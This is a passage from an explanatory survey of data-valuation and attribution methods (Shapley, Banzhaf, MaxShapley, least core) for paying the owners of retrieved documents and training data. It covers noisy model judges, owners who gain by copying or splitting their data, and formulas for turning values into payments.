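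The Jaccard index and Kendall's tau measure rankings, not amounts. The average error in points, which Ye and Yoganarasimhan use, would be a better test for payments, but nobody has yet reported it for MaxShapley.

### Two grades for the same answer

A rule that re-runs the model on subsets needs grades that change only when the answer gets better or worse. Patel and colleagues found cases where grades changed even though the answer was no better or worse. In one, the model wrote two answers about whether the author Connie May Fowler was a memoirist. Both said she was and cited the same two memoirs, in almost the same words. The first said she was "definitely" a memoirist and that the source says she wrote memoirs, while the second said the source describes her as a memoirist. The judge gave the first answer 0.3 and the second 1.0.

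The model had written one answer from four relevant documents and the other from the same four plus an irrelevant one, so the irrelevant document appeared to change the score by 0.7 on a scale of 0 to 1. In a Shapley calculation with six documents, this comparison has a weight of 1/30, so the error alone would shift the irrelevant document's value by about 0.02. But there are 63 subsets to grade, and other such errors may not cancel out. Leave-one-out doesn't average over subsets, so if such a pair of grades came from the full set and the full set minus one document, that document's value would be off by the whole 0.7.

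Grading each answer several times doesn't solve the problem. The judge gave these two answers the same two scores in all ten runs, so the average of ten grades would be just as wrong as one. Having the model write several answers from each subset and grading them all would help more, but that multiplies the part of the calculation that takes the most compute.

Key-point scoring avoids errors from small differences between regenerated answers, because the answer is written only once and the judge compares every document with the same short statements. In the Fowler example, the irrelevant document would get a value above zero only if the judge decided that it supported a point.

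It doesn't make the judge reliable in general. The researchers list sensitivity to wording among MaxShapley's remaining problems. The order of the documents matters too. On MuSiQue, with Claude 3.5 Haiku, placing the two relevant documents first raised MaxShapley's Jaccard index by 0.12 compared with shuffling them. In the experiments, the researchers shuffled the documents before every call, which stops any one owner from always benefiting but leaves each query's payments partly to luck. They also warn that model judges tend to favour text written by models, so a human author could earn less than someone who published a machine-written page with the same facts.

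### Documents that are useful only together

The best-score rule cannot represent complementarity. The better of two scores is never more than their sum, so for any pair of documents

```
v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) ≤ 0
```

and the same holds after we add up the points.

In the library example, the shares can still be correct. If the model splits the answer into "this person designed the library" and "this person was born in this town", E fully supports one point and F the other. Each document gets 5, which is also its Shapley value when only the complete answer is worth anything. The rule scores each document alone at 5 instead of 0, but these two errors cancel out when the shares are calculated.

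Equal weights no longer give the Shapley values when a second document can replace one of the pair. Suppose A and B each contain the cause, C contains the date, and the bridge answer earns its 10 points only when it has both facts. The Shapley values are then 1.67 each for A and B and 6.67 for C, while MaxShapley with equal weights gives 2.5, 2.5 and 5. Giving the date a weight of two thirds would correct this, but that weight depends on how many documents contain each fact, and a model asked how important a point is would have no basis for it.

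The split into points can also go wrong. If the model treats the whole library answer as one point, "the library's architect was born in this town", neither document fully supports it. The judge might give E 0.3 and F 0.7. The pair would then score 0.7 instead of 1, and after rescaling to 10, E would get 2.1 and F 7.9. The instructions are meant to prevent this by requiring one reasoning step per point. Splitting an answer this way may be harder for longer chains of reasoning. On the full MuSiQue dataset, which includes questions with more than two steps, the Jaccard index was lower than on the 30 mostly two-step questions, but still averaged at least 0.70. The researchers say their experiment doesn't isolate the reason.

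*Document Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a set of slides, suggests using *Shapley interactions* for documents that depend on each other. These give a number to each pair of documents as well as to each document. A pair's number is the average of how much more or less the two documents add together than separately, which is +10 for E and F and −6 for A and B. But calculating these numbers requires knowing what the model can do with each subset of documents, which is the work MaxShapley was meant to avoid. Anyone paying owners would also still have to divide each pair's number between its two documents.

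The rule also leaves out agreement between sources. If one document fully supports a point, a second one that independently confirms it adds nothing to the score, as Patel and colleagues acknowledge. This matters most for weaker models, like the small Llama model that Ross and colleagues tested.

### Support for an answer and influence on it

The judge in MaxShapley checks whether a document supports the answer, but not what the model would have answered without the document. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that could name Berlin as Germany's capital from its training alone, but cites a page containing that fact. MaxShapley would give that page the full point, while the value function that subtracts the score without documents would give it nothing.

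How often models attach sources after the fact is uncertain. Wallat and colleagues found that they did so for up to 57% of citations. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model and a control. They had the model answer from five passages, copied four words of its answer to the end of a passage it hadn't cited, and ran it again. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger when naming the actor who played the Joker. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of an old Batman episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary. The citation moved to the altered passage for between 9% and 15% of sentences on three datasets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a fourth based on web pages.

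This shows how easily a few matching words can produce a link, though it doesn't prove that the model hadn't used the Ledger article when it first answered. A key-point judge might do better, since it is instructed to look for specific information rather than shared words. But Patel and colleagues haven't tested their method against owners who try to manipulate it.

Checking for support does have practical uses. In some systems, one model shortens the documents before another reads them, so a citation can point to the shortened text instead of the original page. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) recovers the missing sources by testing which original snippets support the text, much as MaxShapley does. It makes clear that this test measures support, not whether the answer depended on the source.

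Paying documents for support rather than influence causes errors in both directions. A document can earn too much if it supports something false. MaxShapley takes its key points from the answer whether or not the answer is right, so if the model took the wrong reopening date for the bridge from a page, that page would fully support the date in the answer and collect C's share. A document can earn too little if its main effect was to keep something out of the answer. In the painkiller example from Chen and colleagues, the most valuable sentence said that the old 5 mg rule no longer applied. An answer that gives only the new dose and who issued it has no key point for that sentence to support.

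Two additional model calls could catch some of these errors. One would grade the whole answer, so the platform could withhold payment when the answer is wrong. The other would answer the question without any documents, to show which points the model can produce without them, and the platform could pay less for those. Neither call would measure the value of the sentence about the old rule, which shows only when the model answers with that sentence removed and the rest of the retrieved text kept.

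## Copied data and noisy scores

The calculations so far use a fixed list of sources, but owners have a reason to change the list once values determine their income. Suppose A's owner republishes the article at a second address and the retriever returns both copies along with B, C and D. Three documents now give the cause of the bridge closure, so each has a Shapley value of 2. A's owner collects 4 points instead of 3, and B's owner drops from 3 to 2.

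Researchers use the term *replication* for entering copies of the same data as separate sources. With three copies, A's owner would get 4.5 points in total, and with four, 4.8. As the number of copies grows, the total approaches 6, which is what A is worth alone. C's owner would gain nothing from copying, because two copies of C would get 2 points each, the same total as one. No other source supplies the reopening date, so C's owner has no overlapping source to take points from.

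*A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019) describes the simplest case of copying. Two sellers offer identical data, so each gets half of the total Shapley value. If one seller enters a second copy, that seller gets two thirds and the other gets one third. The paper calls a payment rule robust to replication if a seller's data and its copies together earn no more than the data would alone, apart from a small allowance.

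The counting rules also fail this test. If payment depends on length, for example, a second copy of A raises its owner's payment from 4.5 to 6.21 points. Only leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value do better than the Shapley value here.

### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value gives every coalition of the other sources the same weight:

```
Banzhaf value of i = (1 ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹) × sum over all coalitions S without i of
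                     [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]
```

The Banzhaf value began as a measure of voting power. According to Wang and Jia, Lionel Penrose introduced it in 1946, and John Banzhaf and James Coleman each reinvented it later.

Document A adds 6 points to the four coalitions without B and nothing to the four with B, so its Banzhaf value is 3. B also gets 3, C gets 4 and D gets 0, the same as their Shapley values. The Banzhaf value also equals the average score of the coalitions that contain a source minus the average score of those that don't, which for A is 8 − 5 = 3.

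After A's owner enters a second copy, each of the three documents with fact X adds 6 points only when both of the others are absent. That is true of a quarter of the coalitions, so each document gets 1.5. A's owner still has 3 points in total and has gained nothing. This table shows what happens with more copies:

| Extra copies of A | Shapley total for A's owner | Banzhaf total for A's owner | Banzhaf total for all owners |
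|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 8.50 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 2.25 | 7.00 |
| 3 | 4.80 | 1.50 | 5.88 |

Copying can still hurt B's owner, though. One extra copy of A cuts B's Banzhaf value from 3 to 1.5, a larger loss than under the Shapley value. A's owner just has no financial reason to make the copy.

### Why copies earn more under the Shapley value

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, prove that this pattern is general under two assumptions. They assume that a source never adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one contained in it (*submodularity*), and that a copy adds nothing to a coalition that already has the original or another copy. Under these conditions, when an owner copies their data, their Shapley total never falls and usually rises, approaching the score of their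 data alone. Their Banzhaf and leave-one-out totals never rise.

The proof relies on the fact that a copy earns something only in coalitions without the owner's other copies. The owner's total therefore depends on what the original adds to the other owners' sources, and replication changes only how much weight each coalition size gets. For A, the weights are:

| Number of other owners' documents present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
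|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution of A | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Shapley weight, one copy of A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shapley weight, two copies of A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Banzhaf weight, one or two copies of A | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

When two copies are placed in a random order, the first tends to arrive earlier than a single copy would. The Shapley weights therefore shift towards small coalitions, where A contributes most, and the total rises from 3 to 4. Under the Banzhaf value, each copy counts only in the half of the coalitions without the other, so each gets half the original value and the total stays the same. With k extra copies, the owner's total is the original value times (k + 1) ÷ 2ᵏ, which falls from the second extra copy onwards. Leave-one-out gives every copy zero because another copy is always present.

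The first assumption matters, as the library example shows. E and F are useful only together. If E's owner enters a second copy, F's Shapley value rises from 5 to 6.67, and the combined value of the two copies of E is only 3.33, down from 5. E's owner loses money by copying because it makes E easier to replace while F remains essential.

Han and colleagues checked both assumptions by training neural networks on three standard datasets, one of forest measurements and two of images. A source's average contribution fell as the coalition grew, and extra copies added almost nothing once every honest owner's data was present. They also proved that slightly altering the copies to avoid detection brings little extra money if the altered copies add little to one another.

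### Paying out the full total

Copying can increase an owner's share when the Banzhaf value is used to divide a fixed sum. After A's owner enters the second copy, the values add up to only 8.5. Rescaling them to add up to 10 gives A's owner 3.53 points, B's owner 1.76 and C's owner 4.71. A's owner now gains from copying, and C's owner gains without doing anything. A second extra copy would lower the rescaled total for A's owner to 3.21, and a third would lower it to 2.55, so A's owner does best by entering only one extra copy.

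The theorem doesn't cover these rescaled payments, because Han and colleagues define robustness by comparing an owner's values before and after replication without rescaling. In their experiments, they plot the copying owner's share of all the values and say that this preserves the trend. It doesn't in the bridge example, where the Banzhaf total for A's owner stays at 3 after the first extra copy but the share rises from 30% to 35%. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, warn that rescaled Banzhaf payments don't inherit the guarantees and need further conditions.

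The problem extends beyond the Banzhaf value. When two sellers have identical data, any rule that pays out the full total and treats identical accounts equally must give each seller half. If one seller opens a second account with the same data, the rule must give each of the three accounts a third, so that seller gets two thirds. To prevent this, a payer has to leave some money unpaid or use information about who owns the accounts.

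### Penalties and entry fees

Agarwal and colleagues choose to leave money unpaid by reducing each seller's Shapley value according to how similar the seller's data is to everyone else's. If, for example, each identical document halved another's payment, A and B would get 1.5 points each before anyone copied anything. If A's owner then entered a second copy, that owner's total would fall to 1 and B's payment to 0.5. This deters copying, but it would also halve the pay of two honest owners whose documents happen to be identical.

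Han and colleagues' own variant, the *Robust Shapley value*, has a milder version of this drawback. It reduces the weight of small coalitions, where a copying owner gains the most. A and B would start with 2 points each instead of 3, and a second copy would reduce the owner's total to 1.6.

*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek, 2019) proposes charging for entry instead. In this market, the sellers are also the buyers, such as hospitals that pool records to train a better diagnostic model. Anyone who contributes data must also submit a task and pay for the improvement on it. The market shares out the payments using a form of the Shapley value. Each copy counts as a new participant, so whoever enters one must make another payment.

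Suppose two hospitals can each train a model that is 60% accurate, and a model trained on both datasets is 80% accurate. Each hospital pays for 20 points of improvement and receives 20 points back. If the first hospital enters its data twice, it pays 40 points and the second hospital pays 20. The formula gives the first hospital 52% of the 60-point total, or 31.4 points, so it loses 8.6 points by copying.

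Ohrimenko and colleagues' proof assumes that data become more useful as other data are added, the opposite of Han and colleagues' assumption. They say their proof doesn't strictly need this assumption, and the hospital example works even though the two datasets overlap. The larger limitation is that every seller has to want the model. A newspaper that licenses its archive to an AI company usually isn't buying a model in the same transaction.

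A simpler fee might still help. Burnat and Davidson point out that a fixed cost for each additional account limits how many are worth opening. In the bridge example, the first extra copy earns 1 point under the Shapley value, the second 0.5 and the third 0.3. A registration fee worth more than 1 point would make all of them unprofitable, though it would also exclude small honest owners.

### Splitting data between accounts

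An owner can also split a dataset among several accounts without copying any of it. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a shell company attack. The attack works when the payer treats each account's data as a single source, which is the usual way to value owners with large datasets.

Suppose the first batch of data raises the score by 6 points, the second by 3 and the third by 1, in whatever order the batches are added. One owner has two batches and another has one. If each owner counts as one source, their Shapley values are 6.5 and 3.5. If the first owner opens two accounts with one batch in each, all three accounts get 3.33, and the first owner's total rises to 6.67. Lee and colleagues prove that splitting raises the expected total whenever the gains from more data shrink by smaller and smaller amounts, as they do here (by 3 and then by 2). Learning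 curves in machine learning often have this shape.

Their remedy is to calculate a Shapley value for each item and pay each owner the total for their items. The first owner then gets 6.67 with either one account or two. In effect, the rule treats everyone's data as already fully split, so owners gain nothing by splitting it themselves. Lee and colleagues prove that this is the only rule that meets group versions of the four Shapley conditions and also gives an owner the same amount however the other owners arrange their data.

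They tested it by training an image generator on 30 logos from each of four brands and dividing credit for the logos it produced. Under the usual rule, splitting Google's and Sprite's images into two accounts each, one with 20 images and one with 10, raised both companies' shares. Each then received more credit than Vodafone for images generated from the prompt "A logo by Vodafone". Under the item-by-item rule, splitting the images barely changed the shares.

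Valuing single items brings back the problem of scoring tiny training sets. Lee and colleagues solve this by filling small sets up to a minimum size with uninformative records, such as real records with shuffled labels. Their rule also doesn't protect against copies, because it treats each copy as a new item with its own value.

Splitting a document can also increase its owner's payment when data are complementary. Suppose E's owner divides the document into two pages that are useless without each other. The library answer now needs three documents, each with a Shapley value of 3.33, so E's owner gets 6.67 instead of 5. Burnat and Davidson use an example like this to prove that no rule can pay every account its Shapley value and also prevent owners from gaining through false identities. The Banzhaf value gives each document 2.5, which leaves E's owner with 5, but rescaling the values to add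 up to 10 brings the owner's total back to 6.67.

Burnat and Davidson also measured the gains in a simulated market. Eight providers each had 60 training examples for a simple classifier. One provider split its data between three accounts, with or without adding copies. The table gives that provider's total payment as a multiple of what it would have earned honestly.

| Rule | Splitting only | Splitting and copying |
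|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per account | 2.40 | 2.39 |
| Equal pay per example | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| Shapley value | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Banzhaf value, not rescaled | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.41 | 0.35 |

The Shapley value was about as easy to exploit as counting examples when data was copied, and much easier when data was only split. Counting examples also takes almost no computation. The leave-one-out figures varied so much between runs that they show little except that there was no reliable gain.

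### Grouping copies before valuing them

Burnat and Davidson's remedy resembles Cluster Shapley. The payer looks for items that seem to be copies, using file fingerprints, text similarity or records of where each item came from. It groups the copies into clusters, keeps one representative of each for scoring, and calculates Shapley values for the clusters. In the simulated market, this lowered the multiple for copied data from 1.74 to 0.96. The remedy did nothing against splitting alone unless the payer knew who owned the accounts, because the divided parts don't resemble one another.

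This is a good result, but the simulated providers had different data, so a cluster of exact copies contained only one provider's items. The bridge example is harder because A, its copy and B would form one cluster worth 6 points, and splitting the points equally between accounts would again give A's owner 4. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that equal division fails in such mixed clusters.

The payer also has to decide how similar two items must be to count as copies. In the simulated market, a similarity threshold of 0.95 stopped the gains from near-copies, but at 0.85 unrelated providers' data was merged and the attacker still earned 1.25 times the honest payment. The range of safe thresholds depends on the data. For photographs, thresholds of 0.90 and above stopped the gains. For news articles, 0.85 and 0.90 worked, but at 0.95 near-copies went undetected and earned 1.78 times the honest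 payment.

### Copying someone else's work

The theorem on replication covers owners who copy their own data. Suppose instead that a rival copies C, the only source of the reopening date. The Shapley and Banzhaf values both give each copy 2 points, so the rival takes half of C's 4 points without contributing anything. Leave-one-out gives both copies zero, so neither the rival nor C's owner earns anything.

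The rival can do further damage by entering several copies:

| Copies entered by the rival | Shapley: C's owner, rival | Banzhaf: C's owner, rival | Leave-one-out: C's owner, rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1.33, 2.67 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 3 | 0.5, 1.5 | 0, 0 |

The Shapley value rewards the rival for every additional copy. The Banzhaf value doesn't, but it reduces C's payment even faster as copies are added. A payer that keeps whatever the rule leaves unpaid could profit by adding copies itself. Under leave-one-out, an AI company that placed one copy of C in its own index would cut what it owes C's owner from 4 points to nothing.

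Lee and colleagues raise a related objection to Han and colleagues' result, arguing that the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out discourage genuine contributors from copying their own data but don't stop "pure infringers" who have only other people's data. Lee and colleagues describe defending against copying and splitting at once as an open problem for general value functions.

Scores alone can't solve the problem of copied data, because they are the same whether two identical documents come from an author and a thief, two honest authors, or one owner with two accounts. Burnat and Davidson make this point about ownership and conclude that a payer needs evidence of where the data came from. If the payer knows which document is the original, it can pay for that one first. Otherwise, removing duplicates before valuing the data might keep the thief's copy.

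### Noisy scores and unstable rankings

Values can also change without any manipulation, because the scores from training runs and model judges are noisy. Wang and Jia examined how this noise affects rankings of training data.

In one study, researchers trained a neural network on small photographs and calculated the values five times, changing only the random choices made in training. The rank correlation between runs averaged 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value. Under leave-one-out and the Shapley value, fewer than 10% of the photographs that belonged in the top half were there in every run, and the same was true of the bottom half.

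Wang and Jia explain the difference with a measure they call the *safety margin*. Take two sources, one of which contributes on average at least τ more than the other at every coalition size. Their order should be clear. The safety margin is the smallest change to the scores that could reverse the order of some such pair. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all coalitions. For n sources, the margins are:

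```
leave-one-out:  τ
Shapley value:  τ × (n − 1) ÷ √( sum over k from 0 to n − 2 of 1 ÷ C(n − 2, k) )
Banzhaf value:  τ × 2^(n/2 − 1)
```

Here C(n − 2, k) is the number of ways to choose k sources from n − 2. Wang and Jia prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest margin of any semivalue. Semivalues are the rules that meet the Shapley conditions other than efficiency.

Equal weights protect the ranking because an error in one coalition's score affects a source's value in proportion to that coalition's weight. With 20 sources, the Shapley value weights a source's contribution to the empty coalition by 1 in 20, but its contribution to a particular coalition of nine by only about 1 in 1.8 million. One bad score for a very small or very large coalition can therefore change the ranking. Leave-one-out is even more sensitive to such errors, because its ranking depends on a single score per source.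 The Banzhaf value weights every contribution equally, by 1 in 524,288, so a single error has little effect.

| Sources | Leave-one-out margin | Shapley margin | Banzhaf margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 τ | 1.90 τ | 2 τ |
| 8 | 1 τ | 4.41 τ | 8 τ |
| 20 | 1 τ | 13.0 τ | 512 τ |

For four retrieved documents, switching from Shapley to Banzhaf values would hardly improve the margin. The improvement becomes very large with many sources, but the formulas assume that every coalition has a score. With thousands of training points, an analyst can score only a tiny sample of coalitions, so the practical advantage of Banzhaf values is smaller than the margins suggest.

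The Banzhaf value makes better use of a sample. Wang and Jia's estimator draws random subsets that include each source with probability one half. It estimates a source's value as the average score of the subsets with that source minus the average score of those without it. Every score therefore helps estimate every source's value, whereas the simplest method uses each pair of scores for only one source. Wang and Jia prove that no other semivalue is a plain difference of two such averages. Some of the stability in their experiments may come from this estimator as well as the weights.

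A stable ranking isn't necessarily a good one, since a ranking by word count would never change between runs. Wang and Jia therefore also tested whether the values were useful, using 13 datasets and neural networks whose training involved randomness. In one test, they gave the wrong label to 10% of the training points and flagged the 10% with the lowest values. The Banzhaf value found the wrong labels best on six datasets, the Shapley value on three and leave-one-out on one. On the photographs, both the Banzhaf value (F1 score 0.22) and the Shapley value (0.15) missed most of the wrong labels, though they did better than flagging points at random, which would score about 0.10.

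In the other test, the network trained more often on points with higher values. The Banzhaf value gave the best accuracy, or tied for it, on 11 of the 13 datasets, but its lead over the Shapley value was usually 1 percentage point or less. These gains are much smaller than the difference in stability.

### Beta Shapley

A version of Beta Shapley, Kwon and Zou's family of semivalues, had the remaining three wins in the test with wrong labels. Two parameters set the weight of each coalition size. Setting both to 1 gives the ordinary Shapley value, and other settings favour small, medium or large coalitions. The winning version favours small ones, where a wrong label is easier to detect.

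The same setting makes replication more profitable. At the extreme, a rule that put all its weight on the empty coalition would pay each source what it is worth alone, so A's owner would get 6 points for one copy and 12 for two. Han and colleagues therefore recommend putting more weight on medium and large coalitions to discourage copying. In Burnat and Davidson's market, a Beta Shapley version that favours medium-sized coalitions paid the copying provider 1.48 times its honest payment, compared with 1.74 times under the ordinary Shapley value. Analysts looking for bad data and payers trying to deter copying thus have reason to choose opposite settings.

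## From values to payments

A Shapley value of 3 means three points of answer quality. To convert these points into payments, a platform has to choose which revenue to share, how much of it to keep, and how to combine the results from many queries. These choices affect what each owner earns even if everyone agrees on the values.

### Payment formulas

Ye and Yoganarasimhan give one formula for revenue from a particular query, such as payment for an advertisement beside the answer, and another for revenue from subscriptions. In both, β is the fraction of revenue that goes to the owners, and the platform keeps the rest.

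```
one query:      β × revenue from the query
                × value of i ÷ sum of all documents' values

subscriptions:  β × subscription revenue for the month
                × average value of i over all queries
                ÷ sum of these averages for all documents
```

A platform with both kinds of revenue adds the two payments together.

Suppose an advertiser pays 2 cents to appear beside the bridge answer, and β is one half. The owners then share 1 cent. The Shapley values are 3, 3, 4 and 0, so A and B earn 0.3 cents each, C earns 0.4 and D earns nothing.

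The two formulas differ once there is more than one question. Suppose users also ask, just as often as the first question, when the bridge will reopen and which buses will run until then. Only C helps with this second question, and it gives the date but not the buses, so the answer scores 4 out of 10. Together, one query of each kind brings in 4 cents, and the owners share 2 cents of that.

| Formula | A | B | C | D |
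|---|---|---|---|---|
| One query at a time | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.40 | 0 |
| Subscriptions | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1.14 | 0 |

The first formula gives C a whole cent for a half-finished answer, because it pays out the query's money whatever the score. That makes sense if advertisers pay as much for a poor answer as for a good one. The second formula pays more for queries with high-scoring answers, which suits a service whose subscribers stay for good answers. But it requires scores that are comparable across queries. If a model judge graded medical answers more strictly than film trivia, medical publishers would earn less for equally good answers.

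To save computation, Ye and Yoganarasimhan suggest valuing a random sample of queries and scaling up the results. Payments are then about right on average, but owners of niche pages get an irregular income. If a page helps answer 100 of a million monthly queries and the platform samples 1% of them, the sample will miss all 100 in about 37% of months, and the owner will earn nothing in those months.

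### Negative values

Some documents make an answer worse. Suppose D describes an outdated detour and lowers the score by 2 whenever it is present. The values of A, B, C and D are then 3, 3, 4 and −2, which add up to 8, so the one-query formula would give A and B 37.5% each and C 50%, and would charge D's owner 25%.

Few owners would agree to a scheme under which they might owe money. Ye and Yoganarasimhan would drop D from this query. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) replaces negative values with zero. Under either method, A and B get 30% each and C gets 40%.

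If the platform replaces negative values with zero before adding up a page's values across queries, it pays for noise. A useless page whose measured value varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 would earn an average of about 0.04 points per query, because only the errors above zero would count. If the platform adds the values first, most of the errors cancel, and the harm a page does in one answer can offset the good it does in another.

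### Royalties for training data

Wang and colleagues designed their scheme for copyright owners whose work helped train a generative model. The owners earn a royalty whenever a user pays for something the model produces. The value function measures how much a coalition's data raise the probability of generating that particular work:

```
v(S) = log [ probability of the work under a model trained on S
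             ÷ probability under a model trained only on
               public-domain data ]
```

Each owner's share of the royalty is their Shapley value divided by the sum of all the Shapley values, with negative values set to zero.

Suppose a user pays for an image. Adding one artist's pictures to the public-domain data makes that image 8 times as likely, adding a second artist's makes it twice as likely, and adding both makes it 16 times as likely. The scores are the base-2 logarithms of these numbers: 3, 1 and 4. The artists therefore get 75% and 25% of the royalty. If their styles were so similar that adding either collection, or both, made the image 8 times as likely, each artist would get half.

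This requires a separate model for every combination of owners, so Wang and colleagues recommend it for a few owners with large collections. They tested it by fine-tuning an image generator on paintings by four artists and, separately, on logos from four brands. The largest shares went to the artist or brand that the generated image resembled. In a similar test with a language model and five collections of text, a collection of medical abstracts had the highest value for producing a medical abstract, and the proceedings of the European Parliament had a negative value.

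The shares therefore follow resemblance, as intended. But the image experiments started from Stable Diffusion, which had already been trained on a very large set of web images. Those images almost certainly included Van Gogh paintings and Google logos, so the tests measured only what further training on the same kind of material added.

More troubling, the four owners got nearly equal shares when the researchers generated logos for Coca-Cola and DHL, which were not among the four brands. The researchers consider this a good outcome because no brand gets a disproportionate amount. But Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google would each collect about a quarter of the royalty on a Coca-Cola logo. The formula pays out the same total whether the owners' data made the image a thousand times as likely or hardly changed its probability. A better scheme would pay out less when v(N) is small.

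Wang and colleagues also propose a way to set β. They calculate the AI company's Shapley value by treating it as one more player and giving every coalition without it a score of zero. For the bridge answer, the company gets 6 points, A and B get 1 each, and C gets 2. The owners together get 4 of the 10 points, so β would be 40%. The company and C's owner split the date's 4 points equally, but the company gets 4 of the 6 points for the cause because it can use either A or B. If ten pages gave the cause, the company would get ten elevenths of those points.

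The company therefore benefits when sources are redundant. The calculation also assumes that no other company could have built the model. If either of two interchangeable AI companies could have built it, C's owner would get two thirds of the date's points instead of half.

### Whether groups of owners would accept the split

Owners who dislike their payments can leave, alone or together. Game theorists call a set of payments stable if no group could do better on its own, and the *core* is the set of all such payments. Harris, Prasad and Trockman (2026), in *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core*, propose paying the owners of retrieved documents on this basis. Their definitions are:

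```
core:        payments add up to v(N), and every coalition S
             gets at least v(S)
ε-core:      payments add up to v(N), and every coalition S
             gets at least v(S) − ε
least core:  the ε-core with the smallest ε for which one exists
```

A variant of the library example shows how the core differs from the Shapley value. Documents E1 and E2 both name the library's architect, and F gives the architect's birthplace. The answer scores 10 if it uses F and at least one of the others, and 0 otherwise.

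| Rule | E1 | E2 | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1.67 | 1.67 | 6.67 |
| Core | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The Shapley values are the same as when E's owner entered a second copy of E. They give E2 and F a total of 8.33, although these two documents could score 10 without E1. Payments in the core must give E2 and F a total of at least 10, which leaves nothing for E1. E2 also gets nothing, because E1 and F could score 10 without it.

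The case for the core is that it predicts how these owners would bargain. Starting from the Shapley payments, F's owner could offer E2's owner 2.50 points for a deal without E1 and keep 7.50. E1's owner could then offer to take E2's place for 2, E2's owner could respond by asking for only 1, and so on until neither earned anything. If F's owner is free to make such deals, a platform that pays Shapley values may lose F to a competitor.

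The case for the Shapley value is that F is useless by itself. If the owners of E1 and E2 are paid nothing, they have no reason to keep publishing, and F's owner loses 10 points if both stop. The core leaves out this threat because it depends only on what each coalition could earn, and E1 and E2 earn nothing without F. It also assumes that their owners compete. If they licensed their documents jointly, neither side could earn anything without the other, and every split of the 10 points between the two sides would be in the core.

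The core is probably better for predicting which owners will renegotiate. If a contract is meant to keep every necessary kind of source in business, the Shapley value is probably the better rule.

In the original bridge example, the core is empty. A and B could each score 6 alone and C could score 4, so their owners would need 16 points, but there are only 10. Harris and colleagues say that a core seldom exists. When answers are either right or wrong, it exists only if at least one document is indispensable, as F is.

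The least core makes the largest shortfall as small as possible. For the bridge documents, it gives 3, 3, 4 and 0, the same as the Shapley values, with a shortfall of 3. A and C, for example, could score 10 together but get 7. Whether their owners would leave over this depends on whether another AI company would pay for an answer written from those two documents, which we can't learn from the scores alone.

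### Calculating the least core

With 32 documents there are more than four billion coalitions to satisfy, so Harris and colleagues check only the ones that seem to matter:

1. Start with a few coalitions and find the payments that make the largest shortfall among them as small as possible.
2. Look for a coalition with a larger shortfall, either by testing random ones or by asking a language model to suggest some.
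3. If the search finds one, add it to the list and solve the problem again. Otherwise, stop.

When several sets of payments are equally good, the method picks the most equal one. According to the researchers, this version of the least core meets all the Shapley conditions except linearity, which lets a platform value each query separately and add up the results.

The test used 32 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a collection of difficult search questions, and 32 created for the study. Each question came with 32 documents. Some contained the full answer, some contained part of it, and the rest were irrelevant. Gemini 3 Flash answered the question using each coalition of documents that the method tried, and a second call marked each answer right or wrong.

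On BrowseComp-Plus, the version that tests random coalitions took a median of about 2,200 model calls to match an earlier sampling method that used 8,192. The versions guided by a language model took a median of 64 to 145 calls but usually left larger shortfalls. Prompting the model for the payments directly, in a single call, came within about 20% of the sampling method's shortfall.

The methods also differed in which documents they paid. Sampling paid 72% of the irrelevant documents. The guided versions paid at most 2% of those, but they paid nothing to up to 47% of the documents labelled as sufficient. Some of those labels were wrong, since only 64% of the documents labelled as sufficient in BrowseComp-Plus led to a correct answer.

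The shortfalls were large under every method. On BrowseComp-Plus, the sampling method's shortfall was about 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, even after excluding the worst 1% of the coalitions used for testing. Some groups that could answer the question alone would therefore get only about 36% of the money. A better algorithm can't do much about this, because if three separate groups can each answer a question, at least one of them must get a third of the money or less. Stability may be impossible for popular questions with many good sources.

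The least core is also sensitive to grading errors. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts an answer written from E1 and E2 alone. Every pair then seems to score 10, and the least core gives each document 3.33, so F loses 6.67 points. The Shapley value also becomes 3.33 for each document, but F loses only half as much.

### Royalties or a fixed fee

All of these rules pay owners according to a measurement, and owners bear the risk that it is wrong. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, ask when this is worthwhile for musicians whose recordings train a music generator. In their model, a platform licenses a musician's whole catalog for a fixed fee plus a royalty on the revenue it attributes to that catalog. Musicians prefer steady income, and each has a number for how strongly they dislike risk. The recommended royalty rate is

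```
royalty rate = informativeness ÷ risk aversion   (limited to 0–1)
```

Informativeness measures how much a catalog's true contribution rises, on average, when its measured contribution rises by one unit. It is 0 if the measurement is pure noise and 1 if it needs no correction. More of the payment should come from the fixed fee when the measurement is noisier. For example, with a risk aversion of 2, the royalty rate is 25% when informativeness is 0.5 and 2.5% when it is 0.05.

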